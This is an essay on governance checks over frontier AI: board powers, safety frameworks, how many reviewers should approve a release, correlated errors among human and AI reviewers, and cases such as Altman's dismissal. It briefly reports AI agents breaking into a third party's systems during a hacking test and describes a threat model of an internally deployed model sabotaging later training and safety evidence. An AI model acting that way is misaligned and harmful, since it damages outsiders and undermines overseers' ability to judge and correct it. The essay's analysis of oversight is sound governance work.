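# Checks and balances over the development, use and release of advanced AI

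## What is decided when an AI system is built, used or released

A small number of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build advanced AI systems. Their general-purpose models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and other data, and can then write software, answer questions or carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that roughly matches or exceeds the most capable in existence. Before a frontier model reaches the public, the chief executive and a few colleagues usually decide whether to train it, whether to use it inside the company, and whether to let outsiders use it and on what terms.

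Checks and balances are arrangements that give people other than the decision-maker some power over a decision. The phrase comes from constitutional government, where a legislature, an executive and the courts can each obstruct the others. Those who could hold such power over AI include company boards, outside oversight bodies, testing organisations, governments, courts and the public. What any of them could usefully do depends on the decision, because a company can reverse some decisions quickly but can never reverse others.

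### Five decisions about one model

This section follows an imaginary frontier model from the first day of training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. We divide external deployment further, because how much the company can undo depends a great deal on whether it lends the model to ten partners, sells access to it or gives it away.

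Developing an AI system begins with the decision to start a training run. For weeks or months the company runs thousands of specialised chips to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Executives approve the budget and can stop the run. A model can cause harm before it is released, because developers also have their models practise and sit tests on tasks that involve live tools and networks. In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents compromised a third party's systems while working through a hacking test, in what is known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets). A company that halts a run loses time and money, and it can delete the weights, but neither step undoes a break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, the phase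 in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

The next decision is whether to use the model inside the company, where engineers have it write code, run experiments and help build its successor, often without any formal release. Executives make this decision too, and outsiders may not hear of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the worst case, in which a model with wide access inside an AI company could tamper with the training of later models and with the evidence people use to judge whether those models are safe. The company can switch the model off in minutes, but unnoticed sabotage would remain in whatever the model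 had helped to make.

The company may then give access to selected partners. OpenAI, for example, planned to open the advanced hacking abilities of its Astra model to a small group of testers first, and then to more people doing defensive security work (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The company's choice of partners also determines who gets a head start over everyone else. A partner may misuse the model or guard it badly. The company can end access at any time, but the partner keeps whatever it has learned or built.

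Selling access lets the general public use the model. Customers send requests over the internet to a model running on servers the company controls, so the company can watch for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. Criminals can do damage before the company notices, and withdrawing the model hurts honest customers who have built their work around it. Executives make this decision too, although in the United States the federal government gained a say in it during 2026. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this arrangement a de facto licensing system.

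Finally, the company may publish the weights, so that anyone can download and run the model. The weights cannot be recalled afterwards, so a check on this decision can work only before they are published. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers of such models often cannot monitor their use, and that people who have the weights can remove the safeguards, frequently with very little computing power. Ball nonetheless judged in April 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, and warned that this could change with later models.

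### Boards, benefit corporations and safety frameworks

A company's board of directors appoints, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders normally elect the directors, who owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose, which the directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns.

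Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees the company tries to insulate from any financial interest in it. Under the original 2023 plan, quoted in the forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees were to elect a majority of the board within four years. A commenter on the post argued that Anthropic's legal form would let its board dismiss the chief executive for the public's sake, even at a huge cost to shareholders, and win in court if the directors had followed a reasonable process. This is the commenter's interpretation of the law, not a court's. Even if it is right, the legal form leaves directors to decide whether to put the public first.

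A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the "High" threshold, and also during development for a model at the "Critical" threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI found early evidence that its model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, meaning roughly that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without a person guiding each step. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its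 safeguards. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient. Two days later it announced a broad release in its *Safety overview* (2026).

The framework changed what OpenAI did, but the company had written the threshold itself, and it also decided whether Astra had crossed it and how long to wait.

A developer can also rewrite its framework. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic at first promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with plans of its own and separate recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. By July it had issued four more versions. Anthropic plausibly argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful will set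 the pace. It still commits to delay if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead. Still, a promise is a weak restraint if the developer can change it whenever it finds a good reason. Some laws now make these commitments more binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

### What counts as a check

A check is a power held by someone other than the decision-maker to learn of, delay, block, reverse or punish a decision.

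An advisory body can influence a decision but cannot make or block it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, studies a model's test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides. Under OpenAI's framework, leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, whose members have no power to "filibuster". The group may well have more influence from day to day, but only OpenAI's board can reverse leadership's decisions, and it can also demand information.

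Safety testing informs release decisions but doesn't make them. A tester may discover that a model can break out of a secure browser, but someone else decides whether to release it. Regulation is a broader category than checks. A law that lets an agency block a release creates a check, but a law that makes every developer publish a safety framework does not, because it gives no one power over a particular release. Many checks, such as a board's right to dismiss a chief executive, exist without any special law on AI.

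The powers that can make up a check differ in how strong they are and when they apply. Several examples below concern Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months to assess the dangers of its models.

| Power | What its holder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Learn of a decision and the grounds for it | Anthropic's executives send each Risk Report to the board and the Trust after approving it |
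| To delay | Hold a decision up for a time | A compulsory waiting period before release |
| To veto | Stop a decision, without making a different one | Anthropic's board and Trust must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose |
| To reverse | Undo a decision after someone has made it | OpenAI's board may reverse a decision by the company's leadership |
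| To dismiss | Remove the person who decides | A board replaces the chief executive |
| To punish | Impose a cost afterwards | A court awards damages to people whom a release has harmed |

Information is the weakest of these powers on its own, but the others depend on it, since nobody can veto a decision they have not heard of. Punishment works mostly through expectation, because a company that foresees paying damages has a reason to take care beforehand. That reason weakens when the possible harm exceeds anything the company could pay. Developers seem to mind the prospect of being sued, or at least Ball's proposal depends on their minding it. Under the proposal, private bodies authorised by government would oversee developers that volunteer, and in return those developers would be protected from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Oversight in advance would thus replace part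 of the threat of punishment afterwards.

### Two errors, and the abuse of power

Anyone who reviews a model for release can err by approving one that should have been held back (wrongful release) or by holding back one that should have been approved (wrongful refusal).

The harm from wrongful refusal is easy to overlook. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems. The harm could be greater in medicine. Dario Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process, partly because regulators assume that candidates often fail. If AI produces many good drugs quickly, he expects that process to become backlogged. The victims of a wrongful release can often say who harmed them, whereas a patient who dies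 for lack of an unapproved drug may never know that it existed. Officials who fear blame therefore have a reason to refuse too often, though companies that earn money from releases have the opposite incentive.

People also disagree about how to weigh releasing a system that should have been withheld against withholding one that should have been released. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as believing that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that trade. Requiring more people to approve a release will generally reduce wrongful releases and increase wrongful refusals. The size of both effects depends on how many people must agree and how independently they judge.

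An honest reviewer can make either error. A separate danger is that someone uses power over AI for private or political advantage. A company might keep its best model for itself and use it to overwhelm competitors. An official might block a model because its maker had criticised the government. Better judgement would not prevent this, because the person may already be judging correctly what serves their own interests.

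In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, warned that AI could give some group enormous power while bypassing the usual means of democratic oversight. He included companies among the groups that might gain such power, citing the East India Company as a firm that took on features of a state. He worries that AI will soon be something that cannot "safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

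Amodei argues that neither AI companies nor governments should have the final word alone, and that each needs checks on its power. He is not neutral, since the rules he favours would also bind his rivals and he offers his own company's Trust as a model, but his argument also counts against his own company. He applies the same reasoning to government, proposing that officials could block a model only over four named risks (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), with protections against political favouritism.

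### The argument for checks

The general case for checks rests on four premises:

1. The harm from a bad decision may be large and irreversible.
2. The person deciding is fallible, or has an interest in the outcome.
3. Other people bear much of the cost.
4. Review by someone else improves the decision.

OpenAI's own definitions support the first premise. The "severe harm" that its framework aims to prevent starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The likelihood of such harm is debatable, but OpenAI takes the risk seriously enough to pause its own training over it.

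The Hugging Face incident is enough to show that developers are fallible. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools, because it had concentrated on the work it thought riskiest. Developers' interest in the outcome is even clearer, since they compete for customers and investment. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, therefore looks beyond the companies for ways to steer their decisions towards the public interest. The incident is also relevant to the third premise, because the systems that OpenAI's agents compromised belonged to somebody else.

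Critics mostly dispute the fourth premise. Some object on business grounds. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reported that founders and investors were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach. Ball, who argues more carefully, accepts that free societies may legitimately constrain catastrophic misuse but doubts that a central government regulator would do it well. Developers change their models almost weekly, and legal definitions fall behind. Several rules identified dangerous models by thresholds that predated "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training at a late stage. Those rules would therefore have missed models that were plainly at the frontier. This reflects an older point, which Amodei credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs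 well.

Amodei once gave that objection considerable weight. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers were so ill-defined that detailed laws might have added paperwork and missed the real risks, and that Anthropic therefore pressed only for disclosure. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to justify a power to block releases. Ball and Amodei disagree more about who could review these decisions competently, and when, than about whether anyone should.

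The fourth premise holds only for some reviewers. A second opinion helps if the reviewer knows something the company does not, has less to gain from the release, or reasons independently enough to catch a mistake. A reviewer who sees only what the company chooses to show and answers to the company's chief executive adds little besides delay.

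## How many people should have to agree

A company that asks several people to review a release must decide what happens when they disagree. It could release the model if any one of them approves, if most of them do, or only if they all do, which gives each reviewer a veto. Mathematicians and economists have studied this choice since the eighteenth century, mostly for juries and business projects. Their models leave out a great deal, but they can be used to calculate the drawbacks of each rule.

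### Five reviewers

Suppose five people review a model that is either safe or unsafe to release, then vote once. Each misjudges it with probability 0.2, whether it is safe or not, independently of the others.

If the model is unsafe, the chance that all five reviewers approve it is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. The chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Under majority rule, the model is released if three, four or five reviewers approve it, and those probabilities (5.1%, 0.6% and 0.03%) add up to 5.8%. If the model is safe, the chance of wrongly blocking it is 67% under unanimity, since a single mistaken reviewer can block it, 5.8% under majority rule, and 0.03% if one approval is enough.

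| Approvals needed | Chance that an unsafe model gets out | Chance that a safe model stays in |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 67% | 0.03% |
| Two of five | 26% | 0.7% |
| Three of five (majority) | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 26% |
| Five of five (unanimity) | 0.03% | 67% |

Unanimity does very well in the middle column, but it would hold back many safe models. Five fairly good reviewers with a veto each would hold back two in three, and ten would hold back nearly nine in ten.

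### Condorcet's jury theorem

Majority rule does rather well in the table. One reviewer alone would err 20% of the time, while five reviewers voting by majority would err less than 6% of the time, whichever kind of model they review. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. Suppose a group votes by majority between two options, one of which is correct. If the members err independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then a larger group (of odd size) is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. When each reviewer is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 90% of the time with three reviewers, 94% with five and nearly 99% with eleven.

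The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a model can find unknown flaws in well-defended software. There may be no correct answer to whether the public should put up with some extra cyberattacks in return for a useful product, so a large panel that agrees on this has not necessarily discovered anything.

The assumption that each member is right more than half the time can also fail. A reviewer may judge most models correctly but usually misjudge a particular kind, such as models with a new ability that the standard tests miss. If each of the five has a 60% chance of misjudging a model of that kind, the majority misjudges it 68% of the time, and adding reviewers makes an error more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic version of the theorem, in which the facts that reviewers share are sometimes misleading. In that version,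 a larger group still does better overall, but even a very large one can't be right more often than the shared evidence is.

### What each error costs

Condorcet's theorem treats all errors as equally serious, but the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz took into account that some are worse than others. Their 1985 paper *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986, compares two ways of arranging people who judge projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower office and then a higher office approve it. In a polyarchy, several decision-makers can each approve a project alone, so if one firm rejects it, another may accept it. The basic model assumes that all the judges are equally fallible, that each is more likely to approve a good project than a bad one, and that they tell each other only yes or no. Under these assumptions,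 a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones than a hierarchy does.

With two judges, requiring both to approve a project instead of just one changes the outcome only when they disagree. To choose between these rules, we need to know whether the projects they disagree about are worth doing on average. That depends on how common good projects are, how much a good one gains and a bad one loses, and whether the judges more often approve bad projects or refuse good ones.

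Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees that can require any number of approvals. Their method applies directly to the five reviewers. Say that one model in ten is unsafe, that a wrongful refusal costs 1 unit, and that a wrongful release costs C units. The expected cost per model is then:

- under majority rule, 0.1 × 0.0579 × C + 0.9 × 0.0579
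- under unanimity, 0.1 × 0.0003 × C + 0.9 × 0.6723

Compared with a simple majority, unanimity reduces the expected harm from wrongful releases by 0.00576 × C and increases the expected harm from wrongful refusals by 0.553, where C is how many times as bad a wrongful release is as a wrongful refusal. Unanimity is therefore better only when C exceeds 96 (0.553 ÷ 0.00576). A company that sets C at fifty, already a cautious view, should prefer a simple majority to giving everyone a veto.

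The threshold depends heavily on how common unsafe models are. It falls from 96 to about 11 if half of all models are unsafe, and rises to 1,056 if only one in a hundred is.

These were also only two of the five possible rules. All five can be compared by working out how likely the model is to be safe after a given vote. Each voter is four times as likely to approve a safe model as an unsafe one (0.8 against 0.2), and four times as likely to refuse an unsafe model as a safe one. The odds that the model is safe start at 9 to 1. A 3–2 vote for release multiplies them by 4, to 36 to 1, and a 4–1 vote multiplies them by 64, to 576 to 1. Releasing on a 4–1 vote therefore makes sense unless a wrongful release is more than 576 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

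So majority rule is the best of the five rules when that ratio is between 2.25 and 36, four of five is best between 36 and 576, and unanimity is best between 576 and 9,216. Above 9,216, even five approvals aren't enough to justify releasing a model. At a ratio of 100, majority rule and unanimity lead to almost the same loss (0.63 and 0.61 units per model), while four of five leads to half as much.

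It is hard to know what ratio to use. If a wrongful release does hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage and a wrongful refusal costs a billion, the ratio is in the hundreds. But if an unsafe model causes such harm only one time in ten, the ratio drops to the tens, and a majority may again be enough. The ratio would be far higher if the harm could kill millions.

A larger panel can reduce both kinds of error. Since an approval and a refusal cancel out here, the strength of the evidence in a vote depends on the margin between the two sides, not the fraction in favour. At a ratio of 100, four approvals out of five are as convincing as seven out of eleven. The panel of eleven releases 0.2% of unsafe models and holds back 5% of safe ones, against 0.7% and 26% for the panel of five. Sah and Stiglitz proved more generally that when reviewers are equally prone to the two errors, the best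 rule moves closer to a simple majority as the committee grows. They also observed that if reviews cost nothing, an organisation could easily avoid errors. In practice, reviewers are expensive, and few people understand frontier models.

### When a refusal can be reconsidered

A refusal is usually not final, although the discussion so far has treated it that way. A company can come back in three months with better safeguards or new test results, but it can't withdraw a model's weights once they are published.

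The number of approvals a company should require depends partly on whether a refusal is permanent. Suppose a wrongful release is ten times as bad as never releasing a safe model. Majority rule is then best. If a refusal lasts only a few months and is a twentieth as bad as a permanent one, a wrongful release is 200 times as bad as refusing a safe model, and the company should require four approvals out of five. A release the company can undo, such as access for ten partners that it can end the same day, needs fewer approvals than publishing the same model's weights.

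Letting the company resubmit a model also reduces the main drawback of a strict rule. Suppose it may submit a model up to ten times, each time to five new reviewers with fresh evidence. Under unanimity, a safe model gets through 98% of the time, after about three attempts on average, and an unsafe one gets through 0.3% of the time. Both figures are better than those for a single majority vote. Resubmission is much riskier under majority rule, where ten attempts would let out 45% of unsafe models.

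If the company brings the same model back to the same five people without fresh evidence, they will make much the same errors as before, and the only change may be that they have less patience.

### Reviewers who make the same mistake

The 0.03% in the table holds only if the reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose instead that half the time all five reviewers follow one shared briefing, which is wrong 20% of the time, and otherwise judge for themselves as before. The chance that they unanimously approve an unsafe model is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.0003, or about 10%, which is over three hundred times as high. Under majority rule the chance of approving an unsafe model is 13%, so requiring unanimity adds little protection, yet it still holds back 44% of safe models, compared with 13% under majority rule.

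The break-even ratio between the two rules stays at 96. When everyone follows the briefing, both rules give the same result, so the briefing halves both the benefit and the drawbacks of unanimity. Unanimity is no worse a choice than before, but it now provides much less safety than its users might expect.

Reviewers' votes can be correlated even if the reviewers never talk to each other. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but it doesn't remove the causes that votes share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several such causes, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even a hot or noisy room. For AI releases, the most likely common cause is the company's own test results, since reviewers often depend on management for their facts.

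A shared source also changes what a unanimous vote means. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court that tried capital crimes, is an extreme case. Under Talmudic law, if every judge voted to convict, the accused went free. *When Consensus Acquits*, by the political scientist Torun Dewan, explains this rule as a defence against capture. A ruler who controls the court can produce a unanimous verdict whatever the truth, whereas a single dissent suggests that the judges were free to disagree. Once capture is likely enough, a near-unanimous conviction is better evidence of guilt than a unanimous one.

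The five reviewers show the same effect. With the shared briefing, a 4–1 vote can arise only when they judge for themselves, so it still favours safety by 64 to 1. A 5–0 vote may come from the briefing, so it favours safety by only 5.6 to 1. Combined with the starting odds of 9 to 1, a 5–0 vote gives odds of about 51 to 1 in favour of safety, so a company that puts the cost ratio at 100 should release on a 4–1 vote but not on a 5–0 vote. A 5–0 vote becomes weaker evidence of safety than a 4–1 vote once the reviewers follow the briefing more than about 2.5% of the time.

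Few companies would want to reject a model because the whole panel approved it. Dewan's result also assumes a crude form of capture in which every judge is captured, so it does not apply to a court where a loyal majority is enough. It would be more practical to find out how the five members came to agree. Under another Talmudic rule, the most junior judge voted first, before there was a senior opinion to defer to. A panel could go further and have each member write down a judgement before any discussion.

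Discussion afterwards is still worth having, because it spreads information as well as one person's mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that discussion usually improves individual judgements, though it can also set off cascades in which people follow a bad leader.

Developers already use language models to grade and supervise other models, but adding AI reviewers may add fewer independent opinions than their number suggests, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average; choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% for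 random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

These percentages can't simply replace the 50% in the briefing example, because they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A vote on release has only one wrong answer, so the relevant figure is how often the reviewers are wrong about the same model. In another experiment, which is closer to a release vote, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's. The marker gave weaker models too high a score because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them.

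Newer systems still have this problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models built to make such judgements. The two kinds tended to make the same mistakes, and using each vendor's better model did not help. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) suggests that shared errors can also be hard to detect. A checker who doesn't know the right answer can sometimes still catch a model's error because the model contradicts itself, but this doesn't work when several models make the same error consistently.

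Five copies of one AI system are closer to one reviewer than to five, because they share causes of error. Human reviewers do too, so people from the same company who had the same training and read the same documents aren't necessarily independent. A human and a model with different evidence may well be a better pair than two humans or two models.

### How the rule changes the reviewers

The calculations also assume that reviewers vote the same way under every rule. They may not, partly because some may try too hard to get the right result and others may not try hard enough.

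Suppose a panel of five must approve a model unanimously, and one reviewer privately doubts that the model is safe. Her vote makes a difference only if the other four approve, and if four competent colleagues approve, the model is probably safe. With the numbers above, the odds would then be 576 to 1 in favour of safety, even counting her own doubt, so she should approve if she puts the cost ratio at 100. But her colleagues can reason the same way, and then nobody's vote reveals what they think. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) used this argument to show that requiring juries to be unanimous can make both kinds of error more likely.

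*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested whether real people vote this way by putting groups of three or six in a position like a jury's, under majority rule or unanimity. Under unanimity, many participants did vote to "convict" when their own information pointed to innocence, but the groups' decisions matched the theory less well than the individual votes did. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, argued for unanimity in a setting that allows for mistrials and for jurors who talk before they vote. Reviewers who can tell each other their doubts have less need to infer them from votes. People may also simply want to vote for what they believe.

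Another, simpler remedy for strategic voting is to require only four of the five approvals when the stakes don't justify unanimity. The doubter's reasoning holds only when the rule is stricter than the stakes justify. If a wrongful release does more than 576 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, she should refuse even after assuming that the other four approve.

The other problem is diluted responsibility. Someone who knows that four more people will check a model may check it less carefully. Sah and Stiglitz found that even a conscientious office should set a lower bar when another will re-examine whatever it passes, since otherwise the two together would reject too much. Suppose each of five reviewers relaxes, so that their chance of approving an unsafe model rises from 20% to 40%, and a safe one from 80% to 92%. If all five must agree, wrongful releases rise from 0.03% to 1%, while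 wrongful refusals fall from 67% to 34%. That may be a sensible trade, but it means a fifth signature adds less protection than one would calculate by assuming that reviewers don't relax.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that members of large groups may feel less responsible and make less effort, although adding people can also improve discussion and motivation. A reviewer who stops reading misses dangers without getting any better at recognising safe models. Keeping the panel small and making each reviewer sign a separate written judgement help prevent this.

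A company can also give each reviewer a different question. If one person examines the risk of cyberattack and another the risk of biological weapons, neither can assume that someone else has done the work. The jury theorem then no longer applies, because the reviewers are not voting on the same thing. The case for majority rule doesn't apply either, because four people who know nothing about biology shouldn't be able to outvote the one who does. It is reasonable here to give each specialist a veto, but it should cover only their own subject.

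### Deadlock and the status quo

Unanimity can also leave a panel with no decision. If the five had to agree on a refusal as well as on a release, they would reach no decision 67% of the time. Ordinary veto rules avoid this by treating disagreement as a refusal, but that lets an opponent of release win by stalling. If silence counts as approval after a deadline, the developer can win by stalling instead, for example by delivering important documents late. A better arrangement would set a deadline, let the panel extend it once for a stated reason, and then pass an unresolved question to another body that can decide by majority, though that body will sometimes err too.

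Vetoes are often criticised for favouring the status quo, because a single objection can stop a release. Sah and Stiglitz show that this is partly a matter of wording. "Release only if both offices approve" and "release unless either office objects" lead to the same decisions when both offices always answer. They differ when an office is absent, slow or poorly informed, because the second rule stops a release only if an office learns enough in time to object.

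Requiring everyone to agree does favour the status quo. The best defence of this bias is that a refusal can be reversed later, while a release may not be. That defence holds only where keeping the status quo is easier to reverse than changing it. If a dangerous model is already in use, requiring everyone to agree before any change would make it harder to withdraw. Each reviewer should then be able to suspend the model for a short time, and several should have to agree before it is switched back on. If a model would help hospitals or network defenders during an attack, a month's delay may do harm that later approval can't repair. The rule should make the reversible choice easy, whether or not that choice keeps the status quo.

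### The unilateralist's curse

A careful rule at one company doesn't bind anyone else. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, the philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects all of them. One of their examples is a group of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV. Most think it too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

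In this model, everyone wants what is best for all. Each person estimates the value of the step and acts if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, which are independent of each other and as likely to be too high as too low. The first person to act is therefore likely to have overestimated the step's value, much as the winner of an auction has often overvalued the prize. If the step does harm equal in size to a typical error, a lone decision-maker takes it about 16% of the time. With four decision-makers, the chance that at least one takes it is about half. Commercial rivalry would make the problem worse.

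A veto creates the reverse problem, because if each member of a group can block a good step, the most pessimistic member decides the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues show that the mathematics is the same with the sign changed. They mention the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, each of which can block a resolution. Some of those vetoes may reflect a different view of the common good, but others presumably reflect national interest, which none of these models covers.

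Their main remedy is for each member to act as the group would. A majority vote achieves this well in their simulations, because neither the most hopeful nor the most fearful member decides alone. People who cannot hold a vote can still take account of each other's judgments. Suppose one of five developers thinks a model is safe, then learns that the other four, all equally competent, have examined a similar model and judged it unsafe. With the numbers used above, the odds are about seven to one that the model is unsafe, and the fifth developer should hold it back despite its own tests. This reasoning fails if the others held back for some other reason, such as cost.

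Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection that plenty of progress came from people who ignored their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to them. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, makes the same objection and adds that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, that a vote could include the public as well as insiders, and that acting alone may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. The last reply matters most for AI, because companies that earn money from releases are not generally reluctant to release, which leaves bold individuals less to correct. The objection is stronger against vetoes on disclosure,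 since whistleblowers face strong pressure to stay silent.

Firms are often hierarchies inside, as Sah and Stiglitz noted, but together they form a polyarchy, in which any one of them can release a model. Suppose five developers can each build a similar unsafe model, and at each of them one executive decides, with a 20% chance of wrongly releasing it. The chance that at least one developer releases the model is 67%. If one developer brings in five independent reviewers and gives each a veto, its own chance of error falls to 0.03%, but the chance of a release somewhere falls only to 59%. If all five developers used majority panels, the chance of a release somewhere would be 26%. With unanimous panels at all five, it would be 0.16%, provided that the panels did not share their mistakes.

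A veto inside one company is still worth having, especially if its model is well ahead of the rest or if its customers would bear the harm. But it cannot stop the least careful developer from making a decision that affects everyone. National law can bind all the developers in one country, but not those in more permissive countries, so some proposals call for agreements between developers and between states.

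## Who inside a company can stop a release

People inside a company may have the formal authority to stop a release and still be unable to do it. That authority comes from a charter, a contract or a written policy. To use it, a director or reviewer has to hear about the release in time and understand the risk well enough to object. The objection must also withstand pressure from executives, staff, investors and business partners who want the release to go ahead. In 2023 OpenAI's directors used the strongest power most boards have by dismissing the chief executive, and within five days they had to agree to reinstate him.

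### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial business. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and investors could not vote them out. The board had six members: Sam Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders. On 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive. They announced that he had been "not consistently candid" with them, which they saw as a threat to the mission (Caputo 2024, *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*). They gave the public no examples.

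The people whose cooperation the board needed then turned against it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, heard of the decision only just before the announcement. It offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Sutskever, who by then regretted his vote, signed it too. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion and might have collapsed without Altman. Investors lobbied for his return. Late on 21 November the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left.

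WilmerHale, the law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their broad discretion in dismissing Altman, although his conduct had not required it. It also found that they had moved quickly, without warning important partners or holding a full inquiry, and that worries about product safety had not prompted the dismissal. The case is therefore better evidence about how hard it is to remove a popular chief executive than about what happens when a board blocks a model.

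Sutskever described the preparations in a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written the outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying, using material largely from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Secrecy kept Altman from organising against the directors in advance, but it also left them without allies.

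Most of the staff stood to gain from the company's growth, so their revolt was not an independent review, though they may have been right that the board had handled things badly. A board that only held one model back for a month would threaten far fewer people and could probably enforce its decision. It would still have less power than its charter suggests, because an executive has little to fear from ignoring its smaller demands if everyone knows it can't dismiss him.

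### A test in India

OpenAI's directors did not always know about a release in time to object to it. Helen Toner, a former outside director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

Dedicated release reviewers had the same difficulty. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a process for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review their most capable models before first use. In late 2022, Microsoft tested Bing in India using an early, unreleased version of GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the joint board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch once it found out. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that some had and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, an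 OpenAI director heard about the breach from an employee in passing, after a long meeting of OpenAI's board at which Altman had not mentioned it.

No one has reported serious harm from the tests, though some users complained of strange and hostile replies. The tests do show that a right of approval offers little protection when a release can go ahead without it. Microsoft already had the model on its own servers, and its engineers needed nothing from the joint board to connect it to a search engine. A company can build the approval into its systems, so that a model cannot reach outside users until the reviewers have entered their consent. A bank's software may similarly refuse a large transfer until a second employee confirms it. Someone could still deliberately override such a control, but it would prevent staff from releasing a model because they forgot to ask for approval.

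### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

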